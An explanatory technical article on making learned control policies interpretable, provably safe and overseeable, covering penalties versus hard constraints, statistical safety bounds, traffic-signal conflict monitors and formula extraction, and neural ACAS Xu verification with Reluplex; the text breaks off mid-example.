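# Interpretability, Provable Safety and Human Oversight of Learned Control Policies in Safety-Critical Use

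## Learned policies and the three demands made of them

A learned control policy is a computer program, usually a neural network, that decides what a machine does next. Engineers train it rather than write out its rules. Such policies can time traffic lights, drive cars, advise pilots on avoiding a collision and move surgical instruments. A wrong decision in any of these jobs can hurt someone, so regulators, engineers and the public ask three things of a learned policy: that people can understand how it decides, that somebody can prove it safe, and that a human can step in when it goes wrong.

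Nobody yet has a routine way of meeting all three demands. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics specialists, calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. It also says that systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, but that machine-learned systems typically scale better.

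### What a policy is and how training produces one

Mathematically, a policy is a function. It takes the state, meaning what the sensors report about the machine and its surroundings, and returns an action. Consider a car with a single job, to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its state is its own speed, the gap and the other vehicle's speed; its action is how hard to accelerate or brake. If x is the state and π the policy, the action is u = π(x). Both vehicles then move, and the car is in a new state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write this step as

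xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where f is a model of how the machine moves and w stands for disturbances outside its control, such as a driver ahead who brakes without warning. Each action shapes the states that come after it, so a small error now can put the car somewhere it has never practised.

An engineer could write π by hand, for example as a rule to brake whenever the gap falls below two seconds. In a learned policy, π is typically a network with many adjustable numbers, and training sets their values.

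Reinforcement learning does this by trial and reward. The car drives, usually in a simulator, and after every action the training program calculates a reward. It might add a point for each second of progress, subtract a little for harsh braking and a lot for coming too close. The algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) defines this total as J(π) = E[Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ)], where r is the reward, E is an average over possible runs, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

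Imitation learning copies demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers record an expert's states and actions and train the network to predict the action from the state, as *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes it. In the distance-keeping car, this method has a clear weakness. Good drivers rarely tailgate, so the recordings contain few examples of escaping a gap that is already too short, and small copying errors can lead the car into such a gap. Close agreement with the recordings is therefore poor evidence of good driving. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on six versions of a robot policy in which accuracy on recorded demonstrations correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (0.31 on average), while success in a carefully matched simulator correlated with it at 0.92.

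### Understanding: a readable policy or an explained one

A policy is interpretable if a person can read and follow its own decision rule. For the distance-keeping car, that rule could be a decision tree with a dozen branches on gap and speed. An explanation is a separate method's account of a policy's decision, and the policy itself may be unreadable. Researchers call the two approaches intrinsic and post-hoc explainability. *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees and short programs as examples of the intrinsic kind.

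Interpretable policies and explanations are often confused when engineers train a readable surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to imitate an opaque network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies such surrogates as interpretable policies, alongside policies that are readable from the start. For safety, the important question is whether the tree or the network controls the car. If the tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy, and its fidelity (the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the network) affects only how well the car performs compared with the original. If the network stays in control, the tree is only an explanation. A fidelity of 97% then means that a reader of the tree would wrongly predict the car's next action in 3% of situations, and those could be the emergencies. Explanations in words raise the related question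 of faithfulness, which is whether the stated reason produced the action.

A readable rule can still be a bad one. What readability buys is that an inspector can find the fault by looking.

### Proof: a specification is not a training reward

To prove a policy safe, we first need a specification, which is the safety requirement written precisely enough to check. For the car, the specification might be that, from every permitted starting state, the gap is at least the minimum distance at every later moment. Yun and colleagues similarly specify a set of safe states that the machine must never leave, whatever its starting point.

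The training reward combines progress, comfort and safety into one number, and engineers tune it until the policy learns something useful. A policy can score highly on this reward and still violate a requirement. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer, such as a telecoms operator, who receives a policy from a vendor as a sealed program. The vendor may have trained it on a reward that leaves out some of the buyer's requirements, or ignored a safety limit to make the performance look better. The paper proposes testing the policy against the buyer's own requirements.

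Specifications can also be flawed. A car that never leaves its parking space, for example, meets a requirement to keep a safe distance from other cars. GS and colleagues point out that a policy that ends every run immediately commits no violations, so they count a run as a failure if the policy either misses the goal or exceeds the allowed amount of unsafe behaviour.

### Human intervention: who can still change the action

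"Human oversight" covers several arrangements, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort by the human's causal role. If a car cannot change lanes until the driver confirms, the driver is in the loop. If it changes lanes unless the driver overrides it, the driver is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

A person on the loop can intervene before, during or after an action. An engineer who reads the logs every week can correct future behaviour but not a manoeuvre that is already over. Someone who sets limits in advance, such as the distance at which emergency braking triggers, shapes every later decision without being present. Only a person who watches in real time can alter an action under way, and some actions are too fast even for that. Baum and Laux give emergency braking as an example.

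*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts redesign and retraining as a layer of oversight, while *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the word usually refers to people who supervise a system while it runs. The narrower sense is more useful for moving machines, with "review" for what happens before or after operation, because the two fail for different reasons. Review fails when the reviewers miss something, and oversight can also fail because there is too little time to act. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who needs two seconds to look up and start braking covers 60 metres in that time. This delay is the takeover time, which is how long a person needs to resume control after a request or after noticing a fault. Baum and Laux add that a person in the right position also needs the information, ability and authority to act.

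### Why a penalty for unsafe acts guarantees nothing

The obvious way to make reinforcement learning safe is to penalize danger in the reward. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on heating buildings, compares this with the alternative in two lines that apply equally well to a car. Let ℓ be the ordinary cost of a step, such as lost time, and let c be the size of any violation, with c equal to zero when there is none.

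Hard constraint: minimise E[Σ ℓₖ] subject to cₖ = 0 for every k

Penalty: minimise E[Σ (ℓₖ + w·cₖ)], with a weight w > 0

The hard constraint removes every policy that ever violates the limit, while the penalty only lowers those policies' expected scores. Suppose that following closely saves time worth 2 points per trip and leads to one violation in 1,000 trips. With a penalty of 1,000 points, close following loses 1 point per trip on average and earns 2, so the policy with the best expected score follows closely. If the penalty is 10,000 points, following that closely loses more than it earns. But following slightly less closely, which earns 1.5 points per trip and violates the limit once in 10,000 trips, still earns more than it loses. A heavier penalty lowers the expected number of violations but does not rule out any particular violation.

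Brunke and colleagues place such methods on the lowest of three levels of safety, where the system only encourages compliance. Requirements on the second level hold with a stated probability, and those on the third always hold. Their lowest level also includes caps on the average amount of violation, since an average of at most 0.01 collisions per trip permits a collision on every hundredth trip. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that such averages suit wear or battery use but not cases where any violation is a catastrophe. In those cases, the requirement should be zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

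Penalties have a theoretical defence. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe, and that raising it further does no harm. The theorem assumes that the machine moves deterministically and that failure occurs within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. For the car, failure becomes unavoidable when the gap is too short to stop in, some moments before the crash. The result is hard to apply. Engineers often cannot compute the required penalty, which can become enormous if the controller discounts the future steeply. The theorem also concerns exactly optimal controllers, whereas training yields an approximation, and *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that a learned policy may break constraints, especially in situations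 unlike its training. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically match the hard constraint only as the weight goes to infinity.

If the specification tolerates a little risk, the defence fails completely. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, a safe one that earns no reward and a dangerous one that earns a reward but leads to failure. Under their risk limit, the right policy takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. The highest-scoring policy always takes it if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same.

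Yun and colleagues' experiments show this conflict in training. They simulated a vehicle that had to follow a weaving path while staying within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. The path swung out to 2.5 metres, so following it closely meant breaking the safety limit. They trained ten policies per method and ran each for 1,000 episodes. With a low penalty, 1.8% of episodes were safe, while a high penalty made all 10,000 safe but about doubled the typical sideways tracking error, from 0.53 metres to 1.11. Wagner and colleagues likewise report that small penalties give unsafe policies and large ones give timid policies. In Yun and colleagues' second task, where a quadrotor drone flew a loop beneath a ceiling, the high penalty made 99.9% of episodes safe rather than all of them.

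### From a clean record to a guarantee

In the lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues' own method also kept every episode safe, so the trial results cannot distinguish it from the high-penalty policies on safety. Their method passes each action through a safety filter, which corrects actions that would break the specification. Unlike the high-penalty policies, it comes with a proof that the policy and filter together stay safe from every permitted starting state. The penalised policies have demonstrated compliance, which means that they met the requirement in the trials that were run. A certifiable guarantee is a claim about all the stated operating conditions, with explicit assumptions and a proof or statistical bound that an outside body can check. It may then serve as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

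A proof covers every case within a model, even untested ones. It may concern single decisions (open-loop verification) or the policy and the machine running together over time (closed-loop verification). Zikelic (2025), in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, explains one technique for machines subject to random disturbances. It requires finding a function V that assigns every state a non-negative number. V must be at most 1 wherever the machine can start and at least 100 wherever it is unsafe, and it must fall on average with each step until the machine reaches its goal. If V reached 100 in more than 1% of runs, its average would have to rise above 1, so the machine avoids the unsafe states with a probability of at least 99%. A checker can confirm the conditions on V region by region across the whole state space, without simulating any runs.

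The weak point of a safety proof is its model of the system. Brunke and colleagues stress that a guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Yun and colleagues' theorem, for example, assumes known, deterministic equations of motion. If the real car's brakes are weaker than those in the equations, the car may hit something even though the proof is correct.

A statistical bound needs no model of the machine, only trials. Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a strange piece of luck, so the tester rejects every value of p that gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

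(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and hence p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. The 95% confidence means that, over many such test campaigns, a bound calculated this way falls below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

| Trials, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
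| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

After 100 trips without a violation, then, the distance-keeping car might still break its minimum gap as often as once in 34 trips. After 10,000, the rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, or some 300 violations a day for a fleet making a million daily trips. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trips without a violation. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on real robots and found far smaller samples, typically 10 to 20 trials per condition, and no confidence intervals in any of the papers.

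GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which handles any number of failures and reduces to the formula above when there are none. One failure in 100 trials raises the bound from 2.95% to about 4.7%.

All of this rests on assumptions that are easy to break on a road, including that the trials are independent. If 1,000 trips fall into ten days of 100, and everything that could cause a failure, such as fog or a dirty sensor, stays the same all day, the tester has closer to ten trials than 1,000, and the bound is closer to 26% than 0.3%. In a simulator, GS and colleagues can reset everything and draw fresh random noise for each run, which isn't possible on a test track.

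The policy must also stay the same, because a software update makes a new policy and the old trials no longer support the bound. Testing twenty versions and presenting the one with the clean record also undermines the bound, because the developer has partly selected for luck. Gao and colleagues warn of this bias when researchers repeatedly use the test data to choose between versions of a policy.

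Finally, the conditions in use must match the conditions in the trials, because 10,000 trips on dry motorways give no bound for icy roads. GS and colleagues therefore repeat the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise and calculate a separate bound for each. The levels that pass make up the policy's operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the claim holds.

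## Traffic signals with a readable policy and a hardware monitor

Traffic signals split the safety problem between two devices. A controller, which may contain a learned policy, decides which streams of traffic get a green light next. A separate hardware conflict monitor checks the power reaching the lamps and takes over if two crossing streams both have green. The monitor handles this error, the worst a signal can make, however the controller works. The policy must still handle several slower hazards, and for those it helps if an engineer can read its rule.

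### What a learned controller chooses

A movement is one path through a junction, such as northbound traffic turning left. A phase is a set of movements that can have green at the same time without crossing. North American engineers often number each movement as its own phase and run these phases in pairs, but here "phase" means the whole set. A standard crossroads has eight signalled movements and eight compatible pairs, so its controller chooses from eight phases.

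The simplest controllers repeat a fixed timetable, and actuated controllers use detectors to extend a green while cars keep arriving. A learned controller takes vehicle counts or queue lengths as its state and chooses how to set the signals. In *GuideLight*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report that almost all learned controllers pick one of the eight phases every 15 seconds. EcoLight, a lightweight neural controller, only chooses whether to keep the current phase or move to the next, and GuideLight lengthens or shortens each phase of a fixed cycle by five seconds.

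Other timings should stay out of the policy's reach. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, from the US Federal Highway Administration, explains the main ones. The minimum green is the shortest time a green may last, typically 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a limit of 40 mph or less. After the green come the clearance intervals, which are a yellow and, at many junctions, a short red before the next phase starts. On a level road the manual's formula gives

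yellow = t + v / (2a)

red clearance = (w + l) / v

where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, w the width of the junction and l the length of a car. With the usual values of 1 second and 10 feet per second squared, traffic at 30 mph (44 feet per second) needs a yellow of 3.2 seconds. A 70-foot junction and a 20-foot car add 2.0 seconds of red. Drivers who are too close to stop can then reach the junction before the red, and cars already inside have time to leave.

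In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) built these limits into a neural controller for a simulated crossroads. At each decision, their program computes which phases are feasible and blocks the network from selecting any other. It queries the network only when the minimum green and clearance intervals permit a change, so the network can't skip a yellow, though it can still choose a poor order of greens.

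### The conflict monitor

MARC, the regional planning council for the Kansas City area, describes the conflict monitor as an extra piece of hardware at every signalled junction. The controller sends its commands to load switches, which power the lamps. The monitor reads the switches' outputs and compares them with a programming card that records which signals may be on together. If conflicting greens are lit, the monitor overrides the controller and puts every signal head into flashing mode. In its guidance *Flashing Operation*, the Texas transport department (TxDOT) calls for flashing red in all directions after a malfunction. Drivers treat flashing red as a stop sign.

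The monitor reads outputs, so it responds to a fault in the same way whatever the cause. The patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor* lists malfunctioning controllers, faulty load switches, miswired cabinets and improper supply voltages among the possible causes. A neural network that lit two conflicting phases would count as a malfunctioning controller.

The specification is also very small. Eight vehicle movements form 28 pairs, of which eight are compatible, so the card has to rule out the other 20. An outside body can test the device without knowing anything about the policy. Under the test method of WSDOT (2024), the Washington State transport department, a technician removes the monitor from its cabinet and plugs it into a tester that simulates conflicting outputs and supply-voltage failures. In learned-control terms, the monitor is a very simple safety filter,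 and it has an easy fallback because the signals can direct everyone to stop.

The guarantee doesn't cover a conflicting pair that the card wrongly permits. The monitor also reacts only after a conflict has reached the lamps, so it can end a conflict but can't prevent one.

### What the monitor leaves to the policy

A junction can be dangerous even if its lamps show a legal combination at every instant. For example, the signal on a side street can stay red for an hour without any conflict between greens, and drivers who decide the signal is broken may cross on red.

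The monitor also cannot detect queue spillback, which happens when the queue on an exit road grows back into the junction and cars that entered correctly on green stop in the path of other traffic. The monitor checks the lamps and has no information about where the cars are.

FHWA warns that a minimum green shorter than drivers expect risks more rear-end crashes, because one driver brakes for a signal that the driver behind expected to stay green. In separate guidance, FHWA says that a yellow that is too short may leave drivers unable to stop safely.

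Pedestrians need more time than cars do. Crossing 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second takes 17 seconds, and the manual's usual walk signal adds 7 seconds before that, for a total of 24. Jiang and colleagues say the typical research controller gives each chosen phase 10 seconds of green. A pedestrian who set off on that green would still be in the road when the next phase began, even if the yellow and red counted toward the crossing time.

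Fixed timers can enforce the minimum green, the yellow and the crossing time under any policy. Long waits and spillback are harder to prevent, because they depend on the order in which the policy serves the roads over many decisions. To rule them out, an engineer has to know how the policy makes those decisions.

### From a neural network to a formula

The best-known recipe for extracting a readable policy dates from 2018, when Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It turns a neural policy, the teacher, into a decision tree, the student:

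1. Let the teacher control the system, and record each state with the action the teacher took.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the state.
3. Let the tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and look up what the teacher would have done in each.
4. Add these examples to the data, and resample so that states where a wrong action costs a lot of reward appear more often.
5. Train a new tree, repeat from step 3, and keep the best tree.

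Step 3 adds the states that the student reaches through its own errors, which behavioural cloning misses. Trees are also well suited to proof. The VIPER paper includes a tree that provably never loses at a toy version of Pong.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, extract formulas from neural signal controllers with a method called PPL-TSC. The student gives every phase p a score, and the junction serves the phase with the highest:

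U_p = f(x_p) + β_p

Here x_p describes the traffic relevant to phase p, f is a formula that all junctions share, and β_p is a fixed bias for that phase at that junction.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash in the main experiments, writes candidates for f as short Python functions. A review program checks that the code runs, never divides by zero or returns infinity, and respects three principles of traffic control. More traffic must not lower a phase's score, removing the traffic must not raise it, and a phase must not score lower because it is already green. Candidates that fail go back to the language model with a diagnosis.

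Calibration comes next. It leaves f alone and tunes the biases until the student picks the same phase as the teacher as often as possible. Finally, the program runs the student in simulation and calculates

J = F + exp(min(Δ, 0))

where F is the fidelity and Δ is the fraction by which the student shortens average travel time compared with the teacher. A student that is 10% slower gets 0.90 for the second term. One that is faster gets 1, however much faster it is. The language model then receives the formula with its results and writes a variant, which replaces the original only if J rises. By default the search keeps five formulas and runs for at most five rounds, and the language model costs about 3.5 US cents per search.

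The review tests each formula only on sampled traffic states, so passing does not guarantee the same result for the states in between. If the formula is short, a reader can often prove the result for those states too. For example, neither a sum nor a maximum can decrease when one of its inputs increases.

### Five teachers, seven networks

Xie and colleagues extracted student policies from five neural controllers, the teachers, in the CityFlow traffic simulator. They used seven road networks: three single junctions in Hangzhou, a five-junction corridor in Atlanta, and grids of 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Los Angeles and 48 in Manhattan. Each network had five traffic flows, making 35 combinations per teacher. The flows differ little, since four of the five are copies of a recorded flow with each car's departure shifted by up to a minute.

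A "tailored" student has a separate formula for each combination, while a "unified" one uses the same formula across networks. EcoLight appears twice because the researchers also tried a student that could choose any phase, whereas EcoLight can only keep the current phase or switch. In the table, a negative change means trips were shorter than under the teacher.

| Teacher | Fidelity, tailored | Change in travel time, tailored | Fidelity, unified | Change in travel time, unified |
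|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 0.71 | −11.5% | 0.60 | −16.7% |
| FRAP | 0.63 | −11.8% | 0.58 | −12.1% |
| MPLight | 0.73 | −0.5% | 0.69 | 0.0% |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 0.84 | +18.1% | 0.82 | +23.3% |
| EcoLight, any phase | 0.48 | −22.7% | 0.40 | −21.0% |
| TinyLight | 0.64 | +8.4% | 0.61 | +25.2% |

The tailored CoLight students matched or beat their teacher in only 17 of 35 combinations, and the average gain comes largely from places where the teacher performed poorly. In Manhattan, the average trip took 1,669 seconds under CoLight and 608 under its student. MPLight was a stronger teacher there, with an average trip of 195 seconds, and its student was slightly slower.

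The worst results have identifiable causes. EcoLight compares traffic on the green roads with traffic on the red ones, but its student scored each phase separately. When Xie and colleagues gave the student both sets of counts, fidelity rose from 0.84 to 0.94 and trips became 2.7% shorter than the teacher's. For TinyLight, a longer search changed the 8.4% loss to a 1.5% gain.

### A copy can replace a teacher it does not resemble

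In Jinan, closer agreement with the teacher did not mean shorter trips. The unified formula from CoLight matched its teacher's decisions only 15% of the time, yet it cut the average trip from 1,109 seconds to 359. EcoLight's tailored keep-or-switch student matched its teacher's decisions 84% of the time but raised the average trip from 379 seconds to 765. A few errors can compound because a wrong switch changes which phase is green and therefore every later choice.

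Fidelity is a poor guide to how well a student will control traffic. When the researchers selected formulas for fidelity alone, average fidelity reached 0.68, but trips took 14.1% longer than under the teachers. When they selected for travel time alone, average fidelity was only 0.55, but trips took 12.8% less time than under the teachers.

If a city replaces the network with the formula, disagreement between the two does no harm in itself. But the city has to test the formula directly, because tests of the network don't show how a formula that acts differently will perform.

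If the network still controls the signals, the same formula is a bad explanation of its decisions. At a fidelity of 0.73, the tailored average for MPLight, and one decision every 15 seconds, a reader of the formula would mispredict about 65 of the junction's 240 decisions each hour. The true number could be higher, because Xie and colleagues measure fidelity on the same recordings they use to tune the biases, and these contain only states that the teacher reached. PPL-TSC has no equivalent of VIPER's step 3, which Xie and colleagues suggest as future work. Explanations in prose can fail in a similar way. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that when a language model explains a neural controller's choices, its account can differ from the controller's real logic.

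### Reading the Hangzhou formula

One student is simple enough to analyse by hand. It comes from MPLight and controls a single Hangzhou junction with four phases, numbered 0 to 3. Its formula is

f_p = (sum of pressures) + (largest pressure) + 0.15 if phase p is green now

The pressure of a direction is the number of vehicles upstream minus the number downstream, rescaled. The biases for the four phases are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34. In simulation, the average trip took 84.0 seconds with the student, 86.0 with the teacher and 104.0 with MaxPressure, a classic hand-written rule that also uses pressure. The student's fidelity was 0.93.

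For phase 3 to beat phase 0, it needs

f₃ − 0.34 > f₀ + 0.42, and hence f₃ > f₀ + 0.76

If phase 0 is green, f₀ already includes the bonus of 0.15, so the pressure terms of phase 3 must lead by 0.91. If the junction is empty except for one queue waiting for phase 3, that queue's pressure counts twice, once in the sum and once as the largest, so it must exceed 0.455 before the light changes.

The number of cars needed to get a green depends on how the counts are rescaled. A formula that Xie and colleagues extracted from FRAP divides vehicle counts by 17. With the same divisor here, phase 3 would need eight cars to get a green. Seven cars would wait forever at an otherwise empty crossroads, because nothing in the formula grows with time. Average travel time does not reveal this problem, known as starvation. In steady traffic the queue soon reaches eight and phase 3 gets its turn, but at three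 in the morning the queue may stay below eight.

The review could not have caught this, because it examines f before calibration adds the biases and none of its three principles concerns waiting. The biases aren't worth keeping in a replacement policy. Across 175 tests, removing calibration lowered fidelity from 0.64 to 0.55 but slightly improved travel times. Without the biases, the Hangzhou threshold would drop from eight cars to two, although a single car would still be stuck because of the bonus of 0.15.

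Reading the formula also shows that it offers some protection against spillback, since a full exit road lowers the pressure, but doesn't forbid a green into a full road. For example, fifteen cars waiting with ten in the exit road score the same as five waiting with the exit clear. Neither this formula nor any other that passes the review can respond to a waiting pedestrian, because the only permitted inputs are vehicle counts, vehicle waiting times, pressures and the phases themselves.

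A maximum-wait rule would exclude starvation. Run a clock for every red phase that has someone waiting, and reset it when the phase turns green. If any clock has reached T seconds, serve the phase with the oldest clock. Otherwise follow the formula. With n phases and decisions at most s seconds apart, clearance included, no such phase stays red for longer than

T + (n − 1)s

When a phase's clock reaches T, the current turn has at most s seconds left, and at most n − 2 other phases can have older clocks. Each of those phases gets one turn, and then its clock restarts from zero. For four phases, T = 120 and s = 30, the limit is 210 seconds. This limit applies to the phase, not to each car, since a long queue may need several greens. It also requires either detectors that notice the waiting car or pedestrian, or a setting that FHWA calls a recall, which registers demand for a phase automatically.

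Conventional controllers already contain something similar. A maximum green time ends a phase when others are waiting, and a fixed cycle serves every phase in turn. A waiting-time term inside the formula is weaker. The example that PPL-TSC extracted from TinyLight includes 0.5·log(1 + W), where W is accumulated waiting time. If W is in seconds, making up a deficit of 3 points takes 402 seconds of accumulated waiting, and a larger deficit takes longer, with no fixed limit.

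The maximum-wait rule would give the same bound with an unreadable network. Readability helped earlier, because with a readable policy it took only a few lines of arithmetic to show that the rule was necessary.

### Searching without a teacher, and testing without a formula

*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) has no teacher to imitate, so fidelity is not a concern. It builds formulas one symbol at a time with Monte Carlo tree search and rates each by the average travel time it produces in simulation. It had the lowest average travel time on all six road networks tested. At one Hangzhou junction, trips averaged 90.1 seconds, compared with 119.6 for MPLight and 92.3 for π-Light, an earlier method that also produces readable programs. These results suggest that a signal policy can be readable without performing worse, at least in simulators with clean data.

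One of SymLight's Hangzhou formulas gives each movement the score L × D², where L is how full the incoming lane is and D is the share of the junction's vehicles that are in that lane close to the stop line. A phase's score is the sum of its movements' scores. If two lanes have equal capacity and every car is near the stop line, the score grows with the cube of the number of cars, so a lane with two cars scores eight times as high as a lane with one. A lone driver on the side street therefore waits for as long as the main road has two cars near the line. None of SymLight's eight possible inputs measures waiting time, so the search could not have found a formula that accounts for it.

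Xie and colleagues compared PPL-TSC with a version of SymLight they had rebuilt to learn from MPLight. On networks the formulas had not been trained for, median trip times were nearly equal, at 217 and 221 seconds, but PPL-TSC had a lower mean, 233 seconds against 275. The comparison provides little evidence about the original SymLight, because that version learns directly from the simulator.

Kwesiga and colleagues' controller, by contrast, uses an ordinary neural network whose policy nobody can read. The junction is more realistic than in most studies, with all eight phases, minimum greens and clearance intervals. The study compares the controller with actuated control whose timings are optimised for each pattern of demand, which is a tougher baseline than the fixed timetable used in many papers.

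On the demand pattern it was trained on, the network cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. The researchers then changed where the traffic came from and went to. When the new pattern was very different, a network trained on a single pattern did worse than actuated control on the eastbound approach. A network trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements. The exceptions included two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour, where delays rose slightly. The reward adds up everyone's delay, so reducing delay for so few vehicles improves it very little.

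This is a mild form of the problem in the Hangzhou formula. Here the researchers found it because they reported delay for each movement separately. An overall average would have hidden it. Such tests don't establish a maximum wait under other traffic patterns, and the experiment covered one imaginary junction with no right turns or faulty sensors.

### Learned control on real streets

Reinforcement-learning controllers now run some real traffic signals. The British company VivaCity reports that its AI signal control went live in early 2020 and was running three neighbouring junctions in Salford, Greater Manchester, that September. Elsewhere, it describes the product as using reinforcement learning and reports a 23% cut in journey time at one Manchester junction. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet deployed such a controller in the real world, but that was probably already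 wrong.

The size of the benefit depends on how well the old signals worked. In a Cambridge pilot, journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a well-tuned conventional system, according to VivaCity's chief executive, quoted by the local digital programme Connecting Cambridgeshire. The company saw an advantage in better detection of pedestrians and cyclists, and the PPL-TSC and SymLight formulas have no information about either group.

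Zou and colleagues recently trained Traffic-R1, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to control traffic signals. They used reinforcement learning, first on experts' decisions and then in a simulator. The model now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, and the researchers report that it has shortened average queues by more than 5% and halved operators' workload. It writes out its reasoning before it picks a signal phase, but checking whether that reasoning reflects how it made the choice is harder than checking a formula.

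Some "AI" signals don't count as evidence either way. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has run a busy junction since August 2025 and reduced time spent in traffic there by about 30%. The controller simulates traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best of a set of allowable signal plans. Nothing in the description suggests that it uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

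Deployment is still rare. Liao and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that fewer than 5% of signalled junctions in North America use adaptive control, learned or not. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to equipment, since most signal controllers accept only fixed cycles and most cities can reliably measure only traffic flow. They also argue that an unpredictable order of phases confuses drivers and could cause accidents.

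The field results cover journey times, queues and workload. To judge safety, a road authority would also want the longest wait on each movement, the number of times queues blocked the junction, and the crash record before and after deployment. These data would be particularly important in the EU, where the AI Act classifies safety components in road-traffic management as high-risk.

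## Aircraft collision avoidance and the limits of proofs about a network

Aircraft collision avoidance has become the standard test case for proving things about neural networks, even though it is harder to safeguard than a traffic signal. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a signal can fall back on flashing red. A monitor also can't just look for 20 forbidden pairs of movements, as a signal's monitor does, because whether a turn is safe depends on where two aircraft will be a minute from now. Most of the proofs concern single decisions (open-loop verification). When two researchers analysed the networks together with the moving aircraft (closed-loop verification), they found collisions.

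### ACAS Xu and the networks that copied it

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect a coming mid-air collision and advise how to avoid it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored it in a very large lookup table. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space, as Bak and Tran (2022) describe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The networks replaced a table in which an engineer could look up any entry, whereas in the traffic-signal studies a short formula replaced a network.

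The networks deal only with horizontal turns. Each takes five inputs about the aircraft it steers (the ownship) and the aircraft it must avoid (the intruder):

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | −π to π radians |
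| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Two more quantities determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, has nine. That makes 45 networks, of which only five are used when both aircraft fly at the same altitude.

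Each network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 trained parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

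### How Reluplex proves a property

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for proving properties of such networks. The name joins "simplex", the classic algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, with "ReLU", the type of neuron in these networks. A ReLU sums its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z.

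A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the method. Let its only input x be the intruder's sideways position, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and let it choose between two advisories:

h₁ = max(0, x)  and  h₂ = max(0, −x)

score(turn) = h₁ + h₂

score(clear of conflict) = 1.5

The property to prove is that the network advises a turn for every permitted x, which means that h₁ + h₂ is always below 1.5. Simple bounds don't settle it. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. Reluplex instead searches for a counterexample, an x for which h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5, and proves the property by showing that there is none:

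1. Ignore the two max formulas for the moment, treat h₁ and h₂ as free numbers between 0 and 1, and use simplex to satisfy everything else. One solution is x = 1, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.5.
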